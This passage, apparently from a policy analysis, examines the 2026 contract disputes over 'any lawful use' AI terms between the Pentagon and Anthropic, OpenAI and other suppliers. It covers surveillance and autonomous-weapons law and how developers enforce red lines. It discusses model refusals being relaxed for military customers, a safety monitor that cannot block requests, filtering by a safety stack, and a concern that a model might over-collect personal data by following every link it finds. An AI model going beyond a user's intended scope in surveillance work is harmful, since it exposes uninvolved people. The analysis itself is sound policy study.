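He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as written terms. Those safeguards include the refusals that a developer has trained into a model, which a contract clause does not remove. The instruction could also be read as covering only written policies, but that would leave the Pentagon with models that refuse work their contracts allow.

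Both orders appear in a paragraph headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which also rules out models with ideological "tuning". Hegseth thus treated usage policies and political bias as parts of one problem. But bias makes a model's answers less accurate, while a ban on mass surveillance matters most when the model would be good at surveillance.

The same paragraph requires the Pentagon's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memo, so the department's own limits were open to revision along with its suppliers'.

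### The civilian procurement clause

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for the contracts it runs. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but the supplier would not have had to retrain the model. The supplier would apparently have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy but could have left trained refusals in place. An agency placing an order could also have agreed with the supplier to revise the license, which left room for negotiated restrictions.

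Industry objected, and GSA dropped the broad license in June. The revised clause limited the government to the purposes and scope of work defined in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA released its final text at the end of September, after receiving more than 75 further comments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes many changes from the June version, none of which restores the March license. The clause takes effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule after another round of public comment. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

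Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the final clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, so a usage policy would not block a use the contract calls for. If the June limit on scope still applies, a policy that forbids uses outside the contract's purposes might never conflict with the clause. The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time.

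GSA requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, whereas Hegseth regarded suppliers' constraints mainly as obstacles.

Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final GSA text includes changes industry groups had requested. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. Many companies had objected to the GSA drafts at once, as MIT, Stanford and Caltech had objected together to publication limits in 1984, while Anthropic negotiated alone over the Pentagon's version.

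### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports count seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the morning press release. The official release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists all eight.

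The agreements allow "lawful operational use" on networks that hold secret data and on the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop (2026) described the agreements as formal and signed, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalizing the details. The announcement did not include prices or dates for the models' availability.

About two months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's standard, the Pentagon had found eight suppliers willing to accept it. This is good evidence that the standard is commercially acceptable, but weaker evidence that all eight gave up limits like Anthropic's. Michael described the group as a mix of open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A company that mainly supplies chips or hosting concedes less by accepting the standard than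 a developer that has published prohibitions. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model.

### What the law forbids and leaves open

Critics of the "any lawful use" standard argue that the law lags behind the technology. Much surveillance law dates from before machines could find patterns across millions of records, and almost no law deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

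Personal data that the government buys has the least protection. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have generally given people less protection for information they have handed to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception and required a warrant for a suspect's cell-phone location history. The government had compelled phone companies to hand over those records, so the Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar data from a broker. In 2021, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten names some location data as the main exception to the government's freedom to analyze purchased data, but that may overstate how much the ruling protects.

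Some lawful surveillance used to be too expensive to carry out. The same authors point out that no agency has enough staff to read every text message sent in a month, but a model could read them all and score each citizen for "presumed loyalty". Their example is extreme, because a 1986 law generally stops communications companies from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. But a model could draw similar conclusions from the location and browsing records that brokers do sell.

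Agencies also hold Americans' communications that they collected while watching someone else, which is known as incidental collection. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires an order from a special court before an agency targets an American's communications for intelligence. In 2008, Congress let the government target foreigners abroad without an individual order for each one, which also allowed it to collect the messages Americans exchanged with them. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the collection that FISA does not cover, especially overseas. It lets intelligence agencies keep information about Americans under procedures the attorney general approves.

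As the guest authors summarize the result, agencies may not set out to collect Americans' communications in bulk. They may keep what they obtain incidentally but search it only in a targeted way. Such a rule suits an analyst looking up a particular person. It is less clear how it would apply to a model that reads a whole database and reports patterns.

Warren also uses "incidental collection" for the commercial datasets that the Pentagon buys. But an agency that buys a dataset intends to get it, so a ban on intentional surveillance might cover these purchases and miss data that is collected incidentally.

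No US statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren notes, although the laws of war apply to them as to other weapons. The main rule specific to them is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

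The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the setting. This is sensible because a ship's missile defense may have seconds to respond, while a strike on a building can often wait for a person to check. But the organization that wants the weapon also decides how much judgment is enough. People do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon may soon have to apply the term much more often. In the fall of 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an official memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

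| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches, including some demands for location records | Whether an agency may buy the same records without a warrant | The courts, by interpretation; otherwise a constitutional amendment |
| FISA | Targeting Americans' communications for intelligence without a court order | Americans' messages collected while targeting foreigners; data bought from brokers | Congress |
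| Executive Order 12333 | How intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans | Much of the detail, which agencies set in procedures | The president alone |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" human judgment or a required review | Fully autonomous weapons that meet the policy | The Pentagon alone |

The executive branch can therefore rewrite the order and the directive by itself. A defense law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, but does not require their consent. Hegseth's January memo also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael's office with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is not a statute, so the board appears able to waive it.

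The executive cannot amend the Constitution or FISA, but it is usually the first to interpret them. After September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed he had inherent power to approve mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign. The program later moved under statutes and the intelligence court's supervision, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. A supplier with an "any lawful use" contract in 2002 would have had little contractual ground to object while the administration's interpretation stood.

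### Asking Congress to change the law

Supporters of the Pentagon's position can reply that if the law permits too much, Congress should change it. A statute could bind every agency and supplier, whereas a company's prohibition stops mattering when the Pentagon buys from a competitor. Tillipman, who criticizes the Pentagon's approach, also wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. Congress has also sometimes left a practice legal on purpose, and a company that forbids it anyway may be replacing a political compromise with its own view.

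But Congress can take a long time. It ended the bulk collection of phone records about 14 years after the Bush program began. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. A president who wants to keep a power can also veto a bill to remove it, so a simple majority may not be enough. The reply is convincing about who should write the permanent rule. It gives a company much less reason to help with a harmful but lawful use while Congress is still deciding, particularly if the company may decline the business altogether, as Thayer accepts.

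Members of Congress also need to know what the Pentagon has agreed to. Warren asked Hegseth about safeguards in March 2026 and wrote in July that he had disclosed almost nothing about the new contracts beyond "lawful operational use". She asked for the contracts' full text by July 20, and for any plans to revise Directive 3000.09 or to use AI to analyze purchased data. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic in February.

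## The case for prohibitions written by the developer

Anthropic refused to drop its prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. It also refused to drop its prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought the law did not anticipate what AI can do with information the government is already allowed to collect.

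### The usage policy and its exceptions for government

Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it has never provided a model to a customer without a usage policy. Customers agree not to use Claude for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", a phrase that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted. That restriction sounds like a manufacturer's warning about the limits of a product, but some of the prohibitions are meant to prevent harm from things Claude can do. For example, Claude can write persuasive propaganda, and Anthropic forbids covert influence campaigns because of the harm they do.

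US intelligence and defense agencies started using Claude in 2024. Some of their routine work conflicted with rules written for the public, so in June of that year Anthropic announced contractual exceptions for selected agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying another state's influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. Anthropic kept its rules against disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

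Five months later, Anthropic agreed to put Claude on classified networks through Palantir, which already ran a system approved for secret data. By March 2026, Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

Anthropic also adapted its model. Claude Gov, which reached the Pentagon through partner platforms in March 2025, is less likely than the civilian version to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis, PPC Land reported. The company had relaxed both its rules and the model's refusals for the military about six months before the dispute began.

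Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object to the remaining restrictions at the time. While they were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then cleared it for top-secret work. The clearance is limited evidence of consent, because such vetting mainly checks whether a company can protect secrets. The Pentagon's growing use of Claude is better evidence that it could work within the restrictions.

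### The negotiation over "all lawful uses"

When the talks about GenAI.mil began in September 2025, the Pentagon objected to all of Anthropic's usage restrictions at once.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language starting December 4. That month Anthropic proposed changes that would have let the Pentagon use its models widely for cyber and missile defense, according to NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear a "revised POV", and Amodei repeated his red lines.

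On January 15, Amodei sent Michael a long explanation of the safeguards Anthropic wanted. He said that they came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. Michael wanted Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. He called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", as quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

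Michael's disclosures showed that he held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor with its own Pentagon agreement. That is a good reason to examine his conduct, but the stock is not needed to explain his position, because he was asking for the same terms that Hegseth had ordered for every AI supplier.

Drafting was part of the trouble. In a February 15 email to Michael, Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*). By then, Anthropic and the department were also arguing in public. Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth had said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

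### The restrictions Anthropic dropped and kept

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to eliminate "most restrictions", but the court did not list them. Readers can reconstruct part of the list from the reported December offer, Amodei's public statement and the court's description of the January 2026 policy.

| Use of Claude | What happened to the restriction |
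|---|---|
| Analysis of foreign intelligence | Anthropic made an exception in 2024 and kept it |
| Some intelligence collection | Anthropic allowed it by January 2026 |
| Offensive cyber operations | Anthropic allowed them by January 2026 |
| Cyber and missile defense | Anthropic offered broad permission in December 2025 |
| Partially autonomous weapons | Amodei supported them publicly; the prohibition he defended covered only full autonomy |
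| Most other uses forbidden by the Pentagon's version of the policy | Anthropic agreed to drop the restrictions, which the court did not name |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic kept the prohibition |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic kept the prohibition |

The first three rows describe the policy in force in January 2026, and Anthropic may have granted some of those permissions before the Pentagon demanded anything. Still, the policy on cyber operations changed a lot. In 2024, Anthropic's government exceptions kept its rule against malicious cyber operations, but within about 18 months the Pentagon's partners could use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

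The offer also reversed the default. Under a usage policy, a customer needs an exception to do anything on the forbidden list. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that it "largely agreed" to replace that arrangement with permission for all lawful uses except the two it prohibited. If the offer was that broad, the Pentagon could have used Claude to design weapons, which Anthropic's 2024 exceptions had not allowed.

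Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced its two remaining limits through safeguards built into Claude, but the court found that the Pentagon's limits were purely contractual.

Anthropic conceded nearly everything the Pentagon asked for, which makes it harder to portray the company as hostile to military work. It also means that developer-written prohibitions were mostly negotiable, even at the company most committed to them. Anthropic kept the two that its leaders thought were worth losing the contract over.

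### Reliability and autonomous weapons

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons today. But he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense one day, and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital.

Models like Claude sometimes give answers that their developers did not intend or that reflect mistakes in their training data. An analyst who asks a model a question may notice a bad answer before anybody acts on it. A weapon that selects targets and fires by itself has no such check, so the same error could kill civilians or American troops. The risk also grows when a model carries out a series of steps alone, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

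A developer is well placed to make this argument because it has seen how its models fail across many uses. But Anthropic acknowledged in its complaint that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, so its judgment came from general experience with the model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies run their own evaluations before they approve a new Claude model for operations, and Anthropic does not perform or supervise them. The Pentagon also knows far more about weapons than Anthropic does, and it could reasonably reply that an untested use should be tested.

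Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept, according to Amodei. His statement included neither a test that a model would have to pass nor a date for reconsidering the prohibition. A clause that lifted the ban once a model met an agreed standard would have fitted his argument better than an open-ended one. The Pentagon might also have accepted it more readily, because both sides would have known what evidence would end the restriction.

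This argument could stop applying as models improve. Amodei was describing the systems of February 2026, and Anthropic has released more capable ones since. He also said that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and that without oversight they can't be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. Greater accuracy alone would not remove the need for guardrails, because a very accurate model could still obey an unlawful order from whoever controls it. But engineers and lawmakers can build guardrails, so even this part of the case supports waiting until they exist.

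### Surveillance and the scale of analysis

Anthropic's second argument would get stronger as models improve. Amodei was concerned about the personal data that the government can buy without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine many records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for very large numbers of people.

Combining records causes the harm, so a rule about how the government obtains each one may miss it. An agency could follow the law at every step and still end up with a profile of everyone who attended a protest. Anthropic was worried that Claude would succeed at this kind of work, whereas the previous objection was that Claude might fail at the task it was given. In an email to Michael, Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law was not written to address.

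This reason for a prohibition will therefore remain as models improve, unless the law changes. Amodei said such surveillance was legal only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. If Congress required a warrant for the data, or limited what agencies could infer from it, a contract limited to lawful use would also protect Americans, and Anthropic would have much less reason to insist on its own clause.

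The company also gave a narrower reason that does depend on the technology. It thought a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An analyst investigating one suspect could receive details about hundreds of other people because the model followed every connection it found. Developers could reduce that problem with better training and tighter controls on what a model may search.

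Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance. Elected officials can fairly object that this is a political judgment, on which a software company has no special expertise. Anthropic's experience with Claude helps it judge whether the model can identify a target, but helps much less with deciding how a democracy should balance privacy against security.

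### The objection to a private veto

Michael argued that the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say over how it uses AI, a person familiar with the discussions told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Thayer later made the same complaint.

The complaint is stronger when a supplier is hard to replace, because the supplier then has more influence over the military than its contract alone would suggest. Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026) that Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access.

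Michael's most specific evidence concerned a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a red line. If Anthropic proposed this, it was a poor solution, because an officer responding to an attack cannot wait for a supplier's executives to discuss an exception.

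That same month, Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States that Anthropic's models could help stop. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. This may have been the same conversation. An Anthropic spokesperson told NBC News that "every iteration" of its proposed contract would have allowed its models to support missile defense.

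Both accounts could be true. A contract might permit missile defense in general and still leave doubt about whether it covers an interceptor that chooses its own targets. Writing permission for such interceptors into the contract would remove the doubt and make the phone call unnecessary. According to reports of the December proposal, Anthropic was trying to do that.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions apart from its usage policies. Anthropic denied asking for an approval role. It pointed out that it had no access to Claude once the model was in classified systems, so it could not veto anything in practice. The Pentagon would have promised not to do two things, and its own staff would have been responsible for keeping that promise.

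Amodei mainly replied that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He distinguished a general rule, which both sides accept before any operation begins, from interference during one. The one apparent exception was the executive's remark to a Pentagon software vendor, but Amodei had denied any objection.

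This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to run operations, but a less complete one to Thayer and Hegseth's larger point, since a company that forbids a whole category of lawful use influences policy even if it never comments on a mission. Anthropic's remaining defense was that the Pentagon could buy from another company, which Amodei called "the Department's prerogative". The D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations in September and, in doing so, treated balancing the risks of new technology as Hegseth's responsibility.

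The veto objection is also much stronger against the surveillance clause than against the weapons clause. Engineers routinely tell customers what a product cannot safely do, and few people would call an aircraft maker's speed limit a veto over the Air Force. The surveillance clause is harder to defend as engineering advice because it bans a use that works well. But Anthropic did not rely on engineering alone. It told the court that giving up its essential limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which its founders created the company. A supplier can hold that view without claiming any authority over the customer, provided it is willing to lose the sale.

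### Vague terms and uses the Pentagon says it does not plan

The parties did not always describe the two prohibitions in the same words. Amodei's statement referred to "mass domestic surveillance", while the court described a ban on mass surveillance "of Americans". The first would seem to cover a foreign student in Chicago but not an American living in Paris, and the second would do the opposite. Neither phrase specifies how many people an agency must monitor for surveillance to be "mass", or whether searching one purchased dataset would count.

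The scope of the weapons clause was also unclear. Anthropic's original government terms prohibited using Claude "in connection with" lethal autonomous warfare, which could cover software testing or logistics for an autonomous drone. NBC News described the limit as covering "direct use" in lethal autonomous weapons, which would allow most of that supporting work. A contract would need to specify which scope applies.

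Michael also rejected treating defensive weapons differently, telling Amodei in an email quoted by The Next Web that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, because the same interceptor can protect a city or cover an advancing army. MIT's review panel had faced a similar difficulty with vertical-takeoff aircraft in 1969.

Vagueness is a reason to define a term more carefully. The Pentagon's preferred standard is vague too, as the word "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09 shows. But under Anthropic's clause, the Pentagon could end up arguing with a supplier about whether a use was allowed, instead of interpreting the limit alone. The two sides' drafts may not have been very far apart. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

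Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had publicly said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from weapons-targeting decisions. Its supporters could argue that this made Anthropic's prohibitions unnecessary, and Anthropic could ask why the Pentagon was then so determined to remove them. Amodei said that, to the company's knowledge, the prohibitions had never been a barrier to the military's adoption of Claude.

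Anthropic knew only a limited amount because it couldn't see what its military users were doing. But neither incident the government raised in court, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the executive's remark, involved the prohibitions.

If the Pentagon meant what it said, the two clauses would have restricted it little in practice, and it objected in principle to letting a supplier write them. That is a coherent position for a customer that buys from thousands of companies. But stated intentions do not bind later officials, and intentions about weapons can change quickly. Within months Hegseth was proposing an Autonomous Warfare Command. A contract clause would have required the Pentagon to negotiate before using Claude in ways the clause prohibited.

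### The refusal of February 26

Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February 24 meeting where he delivered his ultimatum. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them.

A prohibition can remain in a contract and still have no effect if another clause lets the customer set it aside. The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight before Amodei's reply, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that it had been "framed as compromise" but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". In an email the day before the designation, Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines" and pointed out that US law permits some domestic surveillance.

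Late in the talks, the Pentagon also proposed deleting a clause about acquiring and analyzing data in bulk, according to an internal memo from Amodei that Coinlive summarized. Anthropic considered that clause a core protection against domestic surveillance. The request suggests that the Pentagon had at least some interest in such analysis. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to monitor Americans, because the clause could also have restricted foreign intelligence work, and the account comes from one side of a bitter negotiation.

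Amodei published his refusal on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request, although it would prefer to keep serving the military with both safeguards in place. He offered to keep the models available "for as long as required" on Anthropic's proposed terms while the Pentagon moved to another provider. The deadline passed the next day without an agreement, and Hegseth announced the designation that Anthropic later challenged in two courts.

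## The case for accepting lawful use and limiting deployment

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, a standard Anthropic had refused. It said it could still keep the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third of its own. It planned to enforce them mainly by controlling where its models run and which requests they answer.

OpenAI had already accepted the standard for less sensitive work. On February 9, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate the deployment. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated the agreement for classified networks in only a few days and announced it on February 27, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's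 designation.

### Three red lines and four protections

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists the three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores for citizens. To enforce them, the company runs its models only in the cloud, operates its own safety stack, has staff with security clearances work alongside the military, and relies on some limits in the contract.

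OpenAI argued that this was safer than Anthropic's approach, saying that other developers had weakened their models' safeguards for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) disputed the comparison, reporting that Claude Gov had its own refusals, monitoring and on-site engineers. But the court record later supported OpenAI on an important point, because Claude Gov's monitor cannot block a request and Anthropic cannot see its scores. If OpenAI's filters work as described, they could stop a use that Anthropic would not find out about.

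OpenAI mainly answers concerns about autonomous weapons by requiring that its models run in the cloud. The company will not supply models for "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a computer inside a drone, and it says that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a device. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten replied that a model in a data center could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot does. It could also choose the targets and leave the flying to simpler software. The requirement does exclude weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams their connection, and resistance to jamming is one of the main military reasons for autonomy. But OpenAI may not be giving up much that is practical today. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that current language models are too large and slow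 to run on something like a drone.

OpenAI also says its cleared staff will be "in the loop". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, so a team of engineers could see only a small part of what they do with a model. A national-security lawyer consulted for an Astral Codex Ten post doubted that the military would involve OpenAI's staff meaningfully in sensitive work. The staff might still learn about a questionable project from the people around them.

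The remaining safeguard is the safety stack, which could block a request even if the law allowed it. But OpenAI had also promised the Pentagon all lawful uses, so the Pentagon could accuse it of breach if a filter blocked one. According to thezvi, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought so hard over wording because both believed that a developer with an "all lawful use" contract could not deliberately build a filter against lawful, otherwise safe requests unless another clause prohibited those requests.

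OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack but has not published the clause that grants it. If OpenAI may block lawful requests, it has more power over operations than Anthropic asked for. Anthropic wanted a promise it had no technical means to enforce, whereas OpenAI could refuse a request during an operation and change its filters afterwards. Thayer's institute had warned about that kind of dependence on a supplier. The Pentagon may have accepted this because it trusted OpenAI more, or OpenAI's discretion may be narrower than it sounds. Altman told employees in early March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

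### The February clauses

OpenAI published only excerpts and did not say what type of contract they came from. Lawfare criticized this omission because the type of contract affects what the words mean. Records that The Intercept later obtained suggest that OpenAI amended its 2025 prototype agreement.

The first clause permits the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established" safety and oversight protocols. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the published text does not identify the protocols. An Astral Codex Ten post interprets the later clauses as not automatically overriding this permission.

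The contract's next sentence says the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This would be close to Anthropic's prohibition without the second half, which limits it to uses that another rule already forbids. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so a Pentagon lawyer could conclude that nothing "requires human control" of a particular weapon, in which case the prohibition would not apply. The word "independently" may also exempt a model that picks the targets while an operator has a few seconds to cancel.

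Under OpenAI's third red line, the system likewise may not take over "other high-stakes decisions" if the same authorities require a human to approve them. OpenAI's own example of what it wanted to prevent was a social-credit system, but this wording does not stop a model from assigning the scores if no law or policy requires a person to approve them.

The contract then cites Directive 3000.09 (dated January 25, 2023) as requiring rigorous testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. Testing could catch an unreliable weapon, but it would not prevent the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that passed.

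A second paragraph, on intelligence work, requires any handling of "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The Pentagon already had to obey all of these. The paragraph also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The wording is unclear, but it seems to let the cited laws determine which monitoring is acceptable. Monitoring under even a loose constraint might not count as "unconstrained".

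The term "private information" left the largest gap. It would not have covered location, browsing or financial records that the government bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that no law stopped the government from having AI analyze such records in bulk.

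OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, apparently believed that the law already closed this gap. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyze commercial data at scale, she replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." She was wrong about what the Pentagon does and how it interprets the law, and a company that relies on existing law to enforce its red lines needs to know what the law allows. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that described such purchases, including by the Pentagon. Senator Wyden said the department had bought and analyzed Americans' location and web-browsing data for years.

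The last sentence of the February text bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That 1878 act generally keeps the armed forces from enforcing civilian law, but Congress has authorized exceptions. Like the weapons clause, this sentence follows existing law, including its exceptions.

A source familiar with the Pentagon's talks with AI companies told The Verge that every part of OpenAI's terms depended on whether a use was technically legal. That fairly describes the February excerpts, although it leaves out the safety stack. The written terms gave OpenAI almost nothing beyond what a bare "any lawful use" clause would have.

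### The claim that the contract fixes today's law

OpenAI also said these clauses could be trusted because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow the current standards even if it or Congress later weakened them. Mulligan said the company had meant the law that applied when it signed.

The published contract text supports this claim for at most one rule, Directive 3000.09, which is the only one cited with a full date. The years attached to the National Security Act and FISA are part of their names, and Congress has amended both many times. Elsewhere the contract refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy", which would ordinarily mean the rules in force when somebody uses the model. Writers on Astral Codex Ten and the lawyer they consulted called OpenAI's interpretation highly non-standard.

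If the Pentagon replaced Directive 3000.09 with a policy that required neither testing nor human judgment, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing rule still applied, because the contract cites the directive by date. But the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, so that limit would probably end with the old policy.

Even a contract that successfully froze today's law would protect only against later changes for the worse. It would also preserve the law's gaps on purchased data and autonomous weapons. OpenAI needed a clause stricter than the law to forbid the uses those gaps allow, and it obtained something like one three days after announcing the deal.

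### The March amendment

Altman asked Emil Michael to rework the contract after widespread criticism, Axios reported. Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce it on a Friday, and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published two new sentences on March 2, but the parties had not formally signed them when Axios reported the change the next day. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected its three red lines. It has not released the full text.

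The first new sentence prohibits "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This is broader in one way than the red line OpenAI had announced, because the surveillance does not have to be "mass". But "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Chicago would probably not be protected.

The sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and then names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. This wording could mean that the ban agrees with those laws but applies independently of them, or that the contract prohibits only surveillance the laws already prohibit. The second reading would return OpenAI to its February position. The Intercept noted that the government has described even its most criticized surveillance programs as consistent with the law.

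The word "intentionally" worried critics more. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that the government has long described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raised the same problem about large datasets. An official relied on a similar word in a well-known exchange in 2013. Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". Edward Snowden's disclosures a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

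The word matters most when a model searches a database that an agency collected for foreign intelligence, because the agency could say that the Americans in it were never the target. The word is much less useful to an official who buys records of American phones and asks about the people carrying them, because that search is clearly deliberate.

The second sentence deals with such purchases directly. It records that "the Department understands" the ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called this a needed restriction that went beyond current law, if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith. He then imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it, in comments that thezvi reproduced:

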